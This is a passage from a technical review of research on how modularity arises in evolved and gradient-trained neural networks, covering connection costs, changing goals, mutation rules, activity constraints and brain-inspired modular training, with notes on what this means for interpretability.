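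Espinosa-Soto concludes that sparseness is neither sufficient nor necessary for modularity, but that it strengthens other causes. This seems right about sparseness, but the study doesn't directly test a connection cost. In these simulations, the mutation rates determined how many connections a network had, and no network gained anything by dropping a particular one. With a connection cost, a network's fitness increases when it loses a connection it doesn't need, and on a task with separable parts, the unneeded connections are often those between the parts.

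A recent study of a different kind of network fits this reading. In reservoir computing, a random recurrent network turns an input signal into a rich pattern of activity, and training adjusts only the final readout. Dehghani (2026), in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, evolved such networks to predict a chaotic system. The average connection cost fell from about 68 to about 29, while average Q stayed within 0.002 of zero. Evolution could change only five general settings, such as the network's size and the number of connections per unit, and the units each connection joined were chosen at random. Dehghani sees the constant Q as a sign that selection holds modularity at an intermediate level. A simpler explanation is that randomly placed connections don't form modules, however few there are, at least as modules were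 measured here. The method used to find them doesn't search for the division with the highest Q.

So a connection cost probably raises Q partly by making the network sparser overall and partly by removing unneeded connections between parts. Only the second effect is useful to an overseer, and Q can't be used to tell the two apart.

### What makes the networks adapt faster

The largest differences in the table are in evolvability. Clune and colleagues took 50 perfect networks from each condition, made 1,000 copies of each, and switched the goal from AND to OR or the reverse. The networks that had evolved with a connection cost adapted about 20 times as fast as those that had evolved without one.

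A modular network could switch between AND and OR in three generations because the switch takes only one step of one threshold. In these networks, a unit sends a signal of about +1 for "true" and about −1 for "false". The output is "true" if the weighted sum of the output unit's inputs plus its threshold is zero or more. Suppose this unit receives the left answer and the right answer, each with a weight of 1. With a threshold of −1, it computes AND, because the total reaches zero only if both answers are "true". Raising the threshold to 0 makes it compute OR, because one "true" is then enough. About one copy in 48 gets the required mutation in any generation, so roughly 20 of 1,000 copies would have it in the first generation.

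But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modularity. The networks from the cost condition were also sparser, and the connection cost still applied to them after the switch. Sparseness itself speeds up the search. The algorithm makes about two weight changes per network in each generation, however many connections the network has, so each weight in a network with half as many connections changes twice as often.

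Mengistu and colleagues came closer to separating the possible causes. They studied hierarchy, meaning modules made of smaller modules, using a task with three levels. The network must apply AND to each pair of its eight inputs, then XOR to each pair of results, and then AND to the remaining two. They ran 30 trials per condition, and in the trials with a connection cost, the cost counted in every comparison between networks. Final performance was about the same with and without the cost, but networks evolved with it found a solution sooner, were more hierarchical and more modular, and solved more of the intermediate subproblems. Networks evolved without it tended to mix all the inputs in the first layer.

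To test whether hierarchy was only a by-product of modularity, Mengistu and colleagues added a condition that selected for good performance, low cost and low Q. The resulting networks were no more modular than networks evolved without a cost, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the subproblems, and adapted faster to a new goal. This suggests that faster adaptation does not require modularity, at least as measured by Q.

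The result also suggests that a low Q doesn't rule out functional parts. Mengistu and colleagues counted a subproblem as solved if some unit, or the summed output of some group of units in one layer, separated the "true" cases from the "false" ones. Across their main conditions, the share of subproblems solved correlated with Q at 0.87, so Q is usually a decent guide here. The correlation did not hold under selection against Q, which produced networks with a low Q that still contained parts doing identifiable jobs by this test. The test is weaker than ablation, because a unit can carry an answer that the rest of the network doesn't use.

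Mengistu and colleagues say that sparseness might explain some or all of the gain in evolvability. An experiment could settle this by switching the goal for modular and non-modular networks with the same number of connections and the same performance, then comparing the two. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on the retina task.

### Costs and changing goals together

Clune and colleagues also ran the retina task with a goal that switched between AND and OR at a range of rates, with and without a connection cost. Without a cost, the best switching rates produced about as much modularity as the cost did with a fixed goal. When the goal switched slowly, the cost produced significantly more modularity than the switching did. The two together produced more modularity than the cost alone.

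The result for slow switching is consistent with how quickly Kashtan and Alon's circuits lost their modules under a fixed goal. When switches are far apart, a population has time to lose whatever modularity the last switch rewarded, whereas a connection cost applies throughout. Clune and colleagues suggest that this cost may also help start selection for evolvability, because a network must be somewhat modular before modularity can speed up its adaptation.

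Clune and colleagues' comparison also independently replicates the effect of changing goals on the retina task, which the AI Safety Camp team later failed to reproduce. This is some evidence against the idea that changing goals work only when wiring is scarce, because networks in the runs without a connection cost could use up to 106 connections without penalty. Units were still scarce, however, with at most 14 in the hidden layers. It is unclear why Clune and colleagues found the effect and the AI Safety Camp team didn't, though Clune and colleagues copied Kashtan and Alon's mutation scheme closely, which may have helped.

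### A cost on gates is not a cost on connections

That loss of modules seems to contradict the connection-cost hypothesis, because Kashtan and Alon's experiments also penalized circuits for extra gates.

The conflict is mostly explained by what was penalized in each kind of network. Take a layer of eight units that reads eight inputs. If every unit reads every input, the layer has 8 × 8 = 64 connections. If four of the units read only the left inputs and the other four read only the right inputs, it has 2 × 4 × 4 = 32. The split halves a penalty on connections but doesn't change a penalty on units, since both layers have eight. A penalty on units can even favor mixing the two halves, because one unit that serves both adds less to the penalty than two that serve one half each.

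Penalizing the number of wires would probably not have preserved the modules in Kashtan and Alon's circuits, though. A NAND gate always has two inputs, so the number of input wires is always twice the number of gates. A mutation that moves one input of a gate from a source in its own module to a source in another module changes neither number, so it brings no added penalty and can spread as long as the circuit still works. In the retina networks, by contrast, a unit can have few inputs or many, so a connection between modules is usually an extra one, and a network that drops it avoids the whole penalty for that connection.

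A cost on the *length* of wires might preserve modules even in NAND circuits, since a wire to another module would tend to be longer. Clune and colleagues did not test this, because the networks they evolved for logic problems had the same flexible units as their retina networks. To preserve modules, a penalty has to be larger for a connection between modules than for the alternative. Whether it is depends on the network's units as well as on what the penalty measures.

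### When connections are free

A connection cost would be unnecessary if modular networks were simply better at their tasks. In *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size*, Tosh and McNally (2015) tested whether they are better by fixing the wiring in advance and letting only the weights evolve. The networks had to respond to 100 randomly chosen patterns out of 256 and not to the rest. Tosh and McNally compared three designs with the same number of units: a fully connected network, a network of separate modules with eight inputs and four hidden units each, and a sparse random network with about as many connections as the modular one.

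With 16 inputs, the modular design did worse than the fully connected one in three of four versions of the experiment and equally well in the fourth. With 96 inputs, it did as well or better in three versions, but much worse in a version whose units responded less sharply to their inputs. The 96-input modular networks had 384 connections between the inputs and the hidden layer, compared with 4,608 in the fully connected networks.

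The comparison with the sparse random design is more relevant to connection costs because it holds the number of connections roughly equal. At the two main sizes, the differences were small. But in a series of seven sizes, with only five runs each, the modular networks did far better than the sparse random ones at small to intermediate sizes. A network with few connections may therefore do better if they are arranged in modules. This gives some independent support to the map of the retina task, in which the networks that performed well at the lowest connection cost were modular.

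Evolution won't necessarily find the modular design, even when it has an advantage of this kind. *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* let the connections of the large networks evolve too, without a connection cost. After 10,000 generations the networks had kept half of their possible connections and were no more modular than chance. They also performed worse than networks of the same size with fixed wiring, which suggests that they had got stuck. Starting with no connections, preventing lost connections from returning and raising the mutation rate didn't help, but copying whole modules did. Tosh evolved one small network, duplicated it with its weights, gave the copy new inputs, and repeated this until there were 16 modules. Performance dropped after each duplication, then generally recovered to a higher level than before.

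In *Modularity and sparsity*, Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2016) evolved neural networks for small physical robots that swim and steer toward a light by flapping a tail. Each robot's network had two light sensors, six hidden units and two motor outputs, with 60 possible connections. Fitness depended only on the amount of light a robot collected, so this experiment did not penalize connections either. The team expected sparse, modular controllers to do best and both properties to increase. Over ten generations of ten robots, average fitness doubled, but neither sparseness nor modularity showed a trend.

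Livingston and colleagues nevertheless see support for the idea that modularity evolves as a by-product of sparseness. Within generations, fitness was more strongly related to how sparse certain connections were than to Q, and sparseness and Q correlated at 0.41 across all 100 robots. This evidence is weak because they estimated the effects of Q and several measures of sparseness at once from only ten robots per generation, and the strongest effects changed sign from one generation to the next. A programming fault also made the signals in the hidden units overflow and swing wildly, which made the robots' behavior much noisier.

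Livingston and colleagues also wired a robot's controller by hand so that one sensor controlled the steering and the other controlled the tail's speed, with no connections between the two paths. The controller had a Q of 0.5 and used 4 of the 60 possible connections. On average, the robot collected nearly twice as much light as the best evolved robot did in its best trial. A sparse, modular solution could therefore perform much better than anything in the population, but ten generations of selection for performance did not lead to it.

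## Mathematical explanations of why either pressure should work

It's hard to tell why modules appear in a simulation of a thousand evolving networks, so several groups have studied models simple enough to solve on paper. Most of these models are linear, meaning that every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They leave out a great deal, but they make it possible to trace the modules to a particular assumption.

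### Changing goals in a linear model

In Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, an organism is an N × N matrix A that turns a list of inputs v into a list of outputs Av. The inputs could be the amounts of N nutrients, and the outputs the activity of N genes that use them. The entry a_ij is the strength of the connection from input j to output i. The matrix is modular if its nonzero entries form blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs. A goal is a short list of inputs v, each with a desired output u. Apart from a constant, fitness is

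F(A) = −ε Σ a_ij² − Σ |Av − u|²

where the first sum runs over all the entries of A and the second over the input-output pairs in the goal. The number ε is small, because getting the outputs right matters much more than keeping connections weak.

Each entry of A in the model changes at a rate proportional to the slope of F. This rule is gradient descent on the squared error plus a squared penalty on the weights, so the model describes trained and evolving one-layer linear networks equally well. The model has no population, but Kashtan and colleagues got similar results with evolutionary algorithms.

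Suppose goal 1 is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). The identity matrix, which connects each output only to its own input, satisfies both goals, but it doesn't have the smallest penalty for either goal alone. For the first output, goal 1 requires only that a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) both meet this requirement, but the sum of their squares is 1 for the first pair and ½ for the second. If the penalty is ε times the sum of squared weights over both outputs, it is 2ε for the identity matrix and ε for the matrix whose weights are all ½. A fixed goal therefore leads to a matrix in which every output depends on both inputs.

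To see what switching does, write s for a₁₁ + a₁₂ and d for a₁₁ − a₁₂. Under goal 1,

ds/dt = −4(s − 1) − 2εs
dd/dt = −2εd

so s moves quickly to about 1, while d decays slowly toward 0. Goal 2 requires that d = 1 and does not constrain s, so the two equations trade places. With ε = 0.01, the fast movement takes about a quarter of a unit of time and the slow decay about 50 units. If the goal switches well before 50 units have passed, s and d both stay close to 1, and the only weights for which both equal 1 are a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0. The same reasoning gives (0, 1) for the second output. When the switching is very fast, the connection from the wrong input goes to exactly zero.

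If the goal stops switching, d starts to decay again and the matrix returns to the mixed solution. Kashtan and Alon's circuits likewise lost their modules under a fixed goal. If the goal switches too rarely, each goal acts like a fixed one. According to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect of changing goals in simulations appears only at certain rates of change and can fail to appear in other types of networks.

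Kashtan and colleagues also derived a speed-up, again defined as the time evolution takes under a fixed goal divided by the time it takes under switching. The slowest process runs at a rate of 2ε under a fixed goal and 2 + 2ε under fast switching, so in the two-input example

S = (2 + 2ε) / 2ε = 1 + 1/ε

With ε = 0.01 the speed-up is 101, and with ε = 0.001 it is 1,001. The time under a fixed goal is proportional to 1/ε, so the speed-up grows in proportion to the difficulty of the problem. In the simulations, the speed-up grew as a power of the time under a fixed goal, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0.

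This agreement is weaker than it looks because the model and the circuit simulations measure different times. In the model, a "harder" problem is one with a smaller ε, and the time is how long the matrix takes to settle into its final structure. The simulations counted the generations until a circuit solved the goal. By the simulations' measure, the linear model has no speed-up, because the error under goal 1 shrinks at a rate of about 4 when the goal is fixed and about 2 when it alternates with goal 2. So the model explains why switching goals selects one of many working structures quickly, but not why a population finds a working design sooner. Kashtan and colleagues note that the model has no local peaks for a population to get stuck on, and expect that such peaks would make the speed-up larger.

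The argument extends to more inputs by counting equations. A goal with k input-output pairs gives k equations for the N weights of each output. That leaves N − k directions in which the weights can move without affecting performance, and only the small penalty acts along them. If the goals together contain at least N independent pairs, no such directions remain. In an example with three inputs, the modular matrix had a fitness of −5ε on one goal, lower than the −3.7ε of the best matrix for that goal, but it was the only matrix that solved both goals.

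Switching between goals in this model therefore favors whatever matrix solves all of them, and this matrix is modular only because the goals were built that way. Two unrelated goals usually have no common solution, so the matrix ends up moving around a poor compromise. If the goals share a solution that is not modular, the matrix converges quickly on it.

A linear network could also learn all the goals at once. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that showing it both input-output pairs at every step would lead to the same modular matrix without any switching. This is a serious gap, because no circuit can compute both AND and OR with the same output. They partly address it with a pair of goals whose modular solutions differ slightly in one entry. The matrix first became modular, then moved back and forth between the two solutions. This is closer to what the circuits did, but the change at each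 switch was tiny.

### How many parameters have to change

The AI Safety Camp team gave a more general argument, which doesn't depend on linearity. They call a change of goal modular if there are two networks, one solving each goal, that differ only inside a single module. This definition doesn't explain why evolution or training would find such networks, so the team also argued from the difficulty of searching many dimensions at once. After the goal switches, a typical non-modular network might have to change almost all of its parameters, because it is hard to alter one part without altering the rest. If the module that has to change contains a tenth of the parameters, a modular network can adapt by searching a tenth as many dimensions.

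The benefit of having fewer parameters to change depends on the search method. If each parameter has three possible values, a blind search over 20 parameters has 3²⁰ combinations to try, about 3.5 billion, while a search over two has nine. Gradient descent benefits much less, because it moves every parameter in a useful direction at once. Close to a solution, its speed depends on how unequal the curvature of the error is in different directions. The team tentatively guessed that this inequality grows in proportion to something between the square root of the number of parameters and the number itself. Adapting a tenth as many parameters would then be 3 to 10 times faster. They expected a larger benefit far from a solution, where the search can get stuck. If this is roughly right, changing goals should push trained networks toward modules more weakly than they push evolving ones.

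The argument compares a modular network with a typical tangled one. But as the team realized after their failed replication, repeated switching may favor untypical tangled networks that adapt even faster. For example, suppose a network has computed two numbers, m₁ and m₂, and must then output m₁ + m₂ under one goal and 3m₁ + 2m₂ under the other. If one unit carries m₁ and another carries m₂, both output weights have to change, from (1, 1) to (3, 2). If the units instead carry m₁ + m₂ and 2m₁ + m₂, the output weights are (1, 0) for the first goal and (1, 1) for the second, so only the second weight has to change. A population that keeps switching between these two goals would do better with the tangled units.

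The team's remedy was to never repeat a goal. This removes the tangled network's advantage, but in this example it doesn't give the separated network one. If the goal is a × m₁ + b × m₂ with new values of a and b each time, both networks have to change two weights, because a linear last step can undo any mixing that keeps m₁ and m₂ recoverable. The digit task they proposed has this form. It might lead a network to recognize the two digits separately, but it doesn't favor keeping the answers in separate units afterwards.

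### Which costs favor separated parts

The same freedom to mix signals and unmix them later determines which connection costs can work. The simplest example is a linear network that must copy two inputs to two outputs through two hidden units. If B is the matrix of weights into the hidden units and A is the matrix of weights out of them, the network copies its inputs whenever AB is the identity matrix, so B can be any invertible matrix as long as A is its inverse. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) point out in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* that modular solutions are therefore a vanishingly small share of all solutions.

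In the separated solution, both matrices are the identity, so each input has its own path. In a mixed solution, the first layer rotates the inputs by 45 degrees and the second rotates them back. One hidden unit then carries (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and the other (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and all eight weights have a magnitude of about 0.71.

| Measure | Separated | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 4 | 8 |
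| Sum of absolute weights | 4 | 5.66 |
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0 |

Weight decay, the squared penalty that developers use most often, doesn't favor the separated network over its rotations, because they all have a sum of squares of 4, which is the lowest possible. It does rule out some other solutions. For example, doubling the signal in one layer and halving it in the other raises the sum to 8.5.

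With a penalty on absolute weights, a rotation by an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees has a total of

4(cos θ + sin θ)

which is lowest at 0 and at 90 degrees, where the signals are fully separated. Even one degree of mixing raises the total by about 0.07. Gradient descent can follow this slope all the way to the separated solution, because the pressure on a weight doesn't fade as the weight gets small. A penalty on the number of connections favors separation even more clearly, but it has no slope to follow. At one degree the network has eight connections, just as it has at 45, and the number falls only when a weight reaches exactly zero. Evolution can delete connections outright, so it can use such a penalty. Clune and colleagues' cost belongs in this category, even though it was a sum of squares, because they squared the length of each connection and ignored its weight.

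A sparsity penalty, however, can't make up for information that the task leaves out. Suppose the 2009 model has goal 1 fixed and a penalty that counts connections instead of squaring weights. Each output then needs only one connection, which can come from either input because both inputs equal 1. Four matrices tie for the lowest penalty, and in two of them both outputs depend on the same input. Only the identity matrix also solves goal 2. Changing goals can therefore distinguish between solutions that the penalty can't, by adding cases in which their outputs differ. The penalty can still favor one solution over another when both behave identically in every case, as the separated and rotated networks do. This may be part of why Clune and colleagues got the most modularity when they used both.

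### Nonlinear units and the range of the inputs

Most modern networks use nonlinear units, which can lose information after a rotation unless the network compensates. A common type, the ReLU, passes on its total input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. In the rotated network, (x₁ − x₂)/√2 is negative whenever x₂ is larger than x₁, so the ReLU would output zero and lose the value. The network can prevent this by adding a constant, called a bias, that keeps the total positive. But the bias also raises the unit's activity, which is a disadvantage if activity is penalized, as it is in brains because it uses energy.

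In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this makes separation the best solution. Their network has to reproduce a set of quantities, called sources, using units whose activity can't be negative. It minimizes the average squared activity plus a penalty on the squared weights. They call the result modular if each unit depends on at most one source, a stricter condition than Q measures.

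Take two uncorrelated sources that each average 0 and range from −1 to 1. A unit that carries s₁ alone needs a bias of 1, and so does a unit that carries s₂ alone. A mixed unit that carries s₁ + s₂ needs a bias b just large enough to cover the lowest value the sum ever takes. The rest of the activity cost is the same in both cases, so mixing is cheaper only if

b² < 1² + 1²

that is, if b is below about 1.41. If both sources sometimes equal −1 together, b has to be 2, and separate units are cheaper. If the sum never falls below −1.2, a bias of 1.2 is enough, and the mixed unit is cheaper.

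The general condition has to hold for every weighted mixture of the sources. With weights w_j, and with each source s_j shifted to average 0 and given the sign that makes its lowest value no larger in size than its highest, the condition is

(min Σ w_j s_j)² + Σ w_j w_k ⟨s_j s_k⟩ > Σ (w_j min s_j)²

where the middle sum runs over pairs of different sources and ⟨s_j s_k⟩ is the average of their product. If any mixture violates it, the best network mixes at least some of the sources. What matters most is which combinations of extreme values occur. Statistical independence is sufficient for separation but not necessary, and sources can be strongly correlated and still end up in separate units. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' tests, removing a single data point at a corner of the range switched the best solution from separated to mixed.

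This condition doesn't depend on the strength of the weight penalty, which agrees with the rotation example. The pressure toward separation comes from penalizing activity while requiring it to be nonnegative.

The proof covers only linear networks that reproduce the sources perfectly, but experiments with nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. In one task, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. With ReLU units and both penalties, the hidden layer separated the two answers when they varied independently, but without these constraints it did not. Leaving out images at the corners of the range caused a lot of mixing, but leaving out the diagonal did not, even though this removed many more combinations from the middle.

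Dorrell and colleagues also used the theory to explain why two experiments produced different results about grid cells, neurons that track an animal's position. In one experiment, the possible rewards stayed in fixed places all day, and the cells responded to a mixture of position and reward. In the other, periods with fixed reward locations alternated with periods with random ones, and the cells still coded for position alone. Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, but every combination of the two occurred only in the second. Networks trained on a version of this task represented the two separately until all the rooms had fixed rewards.

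Under this theory, changing goals are unnecessary when the data cover enough combinations of extreme values. The theory still requires a cost, but on activity instead of connections. It also depends heavily on rare combinations. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error in the output, the network ignored very unlikely data points, so in practice a combination probably has to occur reasonably often to count.

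### Noise

Another proposal is that modules evolve because they protect a network from noise. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* lists noise in how genes specify a network among the possible causes, and Tosh lists noise in the weights. The idea is that errors can enter at any connection, so a network with fewer connections between its parts will pass on fewer errors.

Whether this works depends on the kind of noise. In the copying network, suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and every existing connection receives a small random error with variance σ². The average squared error of the outputs is then very nearly 4σ² for the separated network and 8σ² for the rotated one, so this noise acts like a penalty on the number of connections. But if the typical error is proportional to the weight, both networks have an error of 4σ². If missing connections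 are as noisy as real ones, both have an error of 8σ². So noise favors separation here only if missing connections have no noise and weak connections are not much less noisy than strong ones.

Noise of the right kind would have the same effect as an explicit connection cost, making that cost unnecessary. Such noise is better seen as one possible origin of a connection cost than as a rival to it. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) base a training penalty on noise in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. Noise in the fitness score is a separate matter. Simulations of gene networks often score each network on a random sample of disturbed starting states, so the same network can get different scores. *Resolving Anomalies in the Behaviour of a Modularity Inducing Problem Domain* (2021) used the whole distribution of disturbances instead of a sample,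 and modules still emerged.

### Mutations that multiply

Friedlander and colleagues evolved modular networks under a fixed goal, with no connection cost and no noise, by changing only how mutations work. Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplying by a random number is more realistic, because mutations have a roughly additive effect on the energy with which molecules bind, and the strength of an interaction depends exponentially on that energy.

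Their simplest example has two numbers, x and y, and the goal x + y = 1. Goal 1 imposed the same equation on the first output in the 2009 model, and here too every point on the line is equally good at the task. The population spreads out along the line when mutations are additive, but gathers near (1, 0) and (0, 1) when they are multiplicative. A mutation that changes a number by 10% moves it by 0.05 when it is 0.5, but by only 0.001 when it is 0.01, so numbers close to zero tend to stay there. Friedlander and colleagues also solved this example mathematically. Multiplicative mutations are often biased toward smaller values as well, because multiplying by 0.5 may be as likely as multiplying by 1.5, while undoing a halving takes a factor of 2. But modules appeared even when increases and decreases were equally likely.

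They then evolved two matrices whose product had to equal a goal matrix G, a more general form of the copying problem. When G was diagonal, multiplicative mutations produced two diagonal matrices, while additive mutations produced two full ones that did the task just as well. When G consisted of blocks, the evolved matrices had the same blocks. But when G had no zeros, so that every output depended on every input, the matrices became sparse without becoming modular. For a 3 × 3 goal, they had 6 zeros among their 18 entries, the largest number possible. Multiplicative mutations therefore produce sparseness, which leads to modules only if the goal is modular.

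For evolution, this mechanism makes both of the main pressures unnecessary, provided that the goal is modular, mutations multiply the matrix entries and selection isn't too strict. Very strict selection keeps the population from searching widely enough for entries to get close to zero. Friedlander and colleagues expect their mechanism to strengthen the others rather than exclude them. Their result seems to conflict with a test by Clune and colleagues, in which mutations that removed connections more often than they added them did not make networks modular. This may be because those mutations removed a connection in one step, which usually does damage, whereas a matrix entry can shrink gradually while another grows to compensate.

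The mechanism probably doesn't carry over to ordinary gradient descent, which adds a step to each weight instead of multiplying the weight. In the copying network, rotating the starting point of gradient descent rotates the solution in the same way.

### Several patterns from one network

In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) look for a cause of modularity that would work in a stable environment. They point out that the genes that divide an insect's body into segments form a robust module, and it seems unlikely that changing demands on a fly's segments maintain it. But an animal's genes must always produce different patterns of activity in different parts of the body.

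Their simulations were designed much like the later ones in which Espinosa-Soto studied sparseness. Selection favored one pattern of gene activity for 500 generations, then both that pattern and a second one for another 1,500. Again, five of the ten genes had the same state in both patterns and five had opposite states. Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations, and the modules tended to match these two groups of genes. In one population, the best network's normalized modularity score rose from −0.1 to 0.7.

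The reason is that connections between the groups interfere with the task. Suppose "on" counts as +1 and "off" as −1, and a gene switches on when its inputs add up to more than zero. A gene that should be on in both patterns might receive one connection from another such gene and two from genes that are on only in the first pattern. Its total is then 3 in the first pattern and −1 in the second, so it wrongly switches off in the second. Removing the two connections from the other group keeps it on in both patterns. When all ten genes had opposite states in the two patterns, there was only one group, and modularity didn't increase even though every population evolved networks that could produce both patterns.

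Changing goals are unnecessary whenever a single network has to do several partly overlapping jobs. The modularity also lasted at least 10,000 generations without further change in what selection favored, unlike the modules in Kashtan and Alon's circuits. Adding a third pattern, which split the genes into more and smaller groups, increased modularity further. The networks also evolved a new pattern much faster when it combined the states of existing modules than when it was random, so some of the benefit that people attribute to changing goals may not require them.

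It is less clear whether the mechanism works without scarce connections. The model had no explicit connection cost, but its mutation rule kept each gene at two or three incoming connections, and Espinosa-Soto later found a smaller effect in much denser networks. The mechanism also requires the two-pattern task to create interference. The linear copying network also does two jobs at once, but it can mix the signals by a rotation and still recover both perfectly, so having several jobs does not favor separating them.

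## Networks trained by gradient descent with a penalty on wiring

In the linear copying network, a penalty on absolute weights is enough for gradient descent to find the separated solution. Since 2023, several groups have tried such penalties on networks with several layers and nonlinear units. Modules appeared in most of the experiments, but the networks were small and usually lost some accuracy.

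Clune and colleagues' connection cost would not work unchanged with gradient descent, because it ignored the size of the weights. The usual fix is to multiply the length of each connection by the size of its weight.

### Giving neurons a position

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, called their three-step method brain-inspired modular training. They started from the observation that an ordinary network has no geometry. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, changes neither the function the network computes nor its penalty. In a brain, a neuron's position matters because longer connections use more resources.

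The first is to place the neurons in space. Each layer becomes a row of evenly spaced neurons, and the rows lie a fixed distance y apart. A connection from position x in one row to position x′ in the next has length

d = A|x − x′| + y

where A sets how much sideways distance counts.

The second step is to add the wiring to the error that gradient descent reduces:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ d|w|

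where the sum runs over all connections and λ is the strength of the penalty. (Biases carry a similar charge.) If A is zero, all connections are equally long and the penalty is the ordinary one on absolute weights, known as L1. If A is positive, a longer connection has to be more useful to survive. A weight stays at zero unless moving it away from zero would reduce the prediction error at a rate of more than λd, so a connection three times as long has to help three times as much.

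The third step is to swap neurons, typically every 200 training steps. The program ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights, then swaps each of the top few with whichever neuron in the same layer lowers the wiring cost the most. A swap changes neither what the network computes nor Q, because the same neurons remain connected by the same weights. But it changes how heavily the penalty falls on each connection from then on. Without swaps, the network could shorten a strong connection between neurons at opposite ends of their layers only by unlearning it and rebuilding it elsewhere, which would raise the error along the way.

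Liu and colleagues tested this on problems with a known structure. In one, a network with four inputs had to compute two formulas, each using a different pair of inputs. The trained network split into two halves, one for each formula, with no visible connections between them. In another, the network had to compute the distance between two points, and a single neuron came to represent the sum under the square root. On a problem used to compare training methods, L1 alone produced a fairly sparse network without modules, while penalizing connection length and swapping neurons together produced two clear modules.

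Accuracy was slightly lower. The error rose by about a quarter on one set of formulas, eightfold on another and elevenfold on a third, though it stayed small in absolute terms. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

Clear modules did not always have separate functions. A network trained to add two numbers modulo 59 formed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the module. Each module seems to supply part of the evidence for every answer. Liu and colleagues instead compare the modules to voters whose majority decides, but a simple majority of three would usually survive the loss of one voter. On either interpretation, all three modules work on the same task, so the network would fail a test for double dissociation despite its modular wiring.

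The modules also varied from run to run. In the addition task, changing the initial weights by about a millionth produced a noticeably different network, and different random starts led to different numbers of modules. This would be a problem for an overseer who hoped to rely on findings about one model's parts after the model was retrained.

Liu and colleagues also applied the method to a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models. It had to infer the slope of a line from one example and apply it to a new input. The network became extremely sparse, but it encoded the slope nonlinearly in pairs of neurons rather than in any single neuron. All these experiments ran on a laptop processor in at most two hours, and the paper does not establish whether the method works at larger scales.

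### Recurrent networks with a spatial layout

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied the same training to a recurrent network, whose hidden units feed back into each other over time. They arranged 400 hidden units in a square grid and trained the network on 20 tasks that shared subtasks and were modeled on laboratory experiments with rodents and monkeys. In earlier work, networks trained on these tasks developed groups of units that were active in the same tasks, but the groups had no particular location.

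With the length penalty and swaps, about 100 units remained important, and units from the same group became neighbors. The team counted the units that had no member of their own group among their eight neighbors and measured how far each group spread. On both measures, the network differed clearly from 10,000 versions with the important units randomly shuffled. Networks trained with L1 or no penalty did not differ clearly from shuffled versions.

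Some of this grouping is built in, since the method moves strongly connected units toward each other. Strongly connected units were also active in the same tasks, which is the more informative result. The team did not ablate the groups, so it is unclear whether each group is necessary for its own tasks and unnecessary for the rest. The spatial layout does not seem to have worsened the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, which was better than with L1 on the square grid and about the same when the units were arranged in a line, including on a harder set of 84 tasks.

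Achterberg and colleagues also trained recurrent networks with a spatial layout in 2023, using three dimensions and aiming to understand brains. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) reports that penalizing the length of connections in these networks led to clustering and energy efficiency on a simple inference task. The networks had modular wiring, but their units responded to mixtures of task variables, so modular wiring does not require each unit to specialize in one variable. In later spatial networks described in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, the geometry was established first and was partly lost as the networks learned the task.

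### Do the modules make circuits easier to find?

Liu, Gan and Tegmark hoped that visible modules would help researchers understand how a network works. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on networks that classify MNIST digits by searching for the circuit, or small set of neurons, that detects closed circles. A program ran the network on images of an 8 and a 3, which looks similar but has no closed circles. It then copied the activity of one neuron at a time from the first run into the second, and kept the neurons that brought the output closest to the output for the 8. Nainani also searched for a circuit that detects straight lines.

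The mismatch in the table is the average difference between the circuit's outputs and the whole network's outputs, so lower is better.

| Training | Mismatch, circles | Mismatch, lines | Search time for circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 94.8 s |
| L1 with length | 1.80 | 1.47 | 94.3 s |
| L1 with length and swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s |

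Nainani concludes that modular training makes circuit discovery significantly better and faster, but the table supports a weaker conclusion. Most of the improvement comes from L1, which doesn't take geometry into account. The full method beats L1 on circles, but on lines the difference is 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.3 on each figure. The search got only about 2% faster. Swapping also raised the memory needed for training by about half and made training much slower. The experiment covers one dataset and one simple type of network, so it doesn't rule out larger benefits elsewhere.

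### Agents that move through a grid

Soligo and colleagues provide the best functional evidence for a length penalty. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In one environment, the agent had to reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. A second environment was a three-dimensional version of the first. In a third, the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys. The agent received the positions of objects relative to itself and chose a direction to move. Its reward was 1 for reaching its target and 0 otherwise, so the average reward is also the success rate. The network that chose the moves had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

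Their penalty was

λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1)

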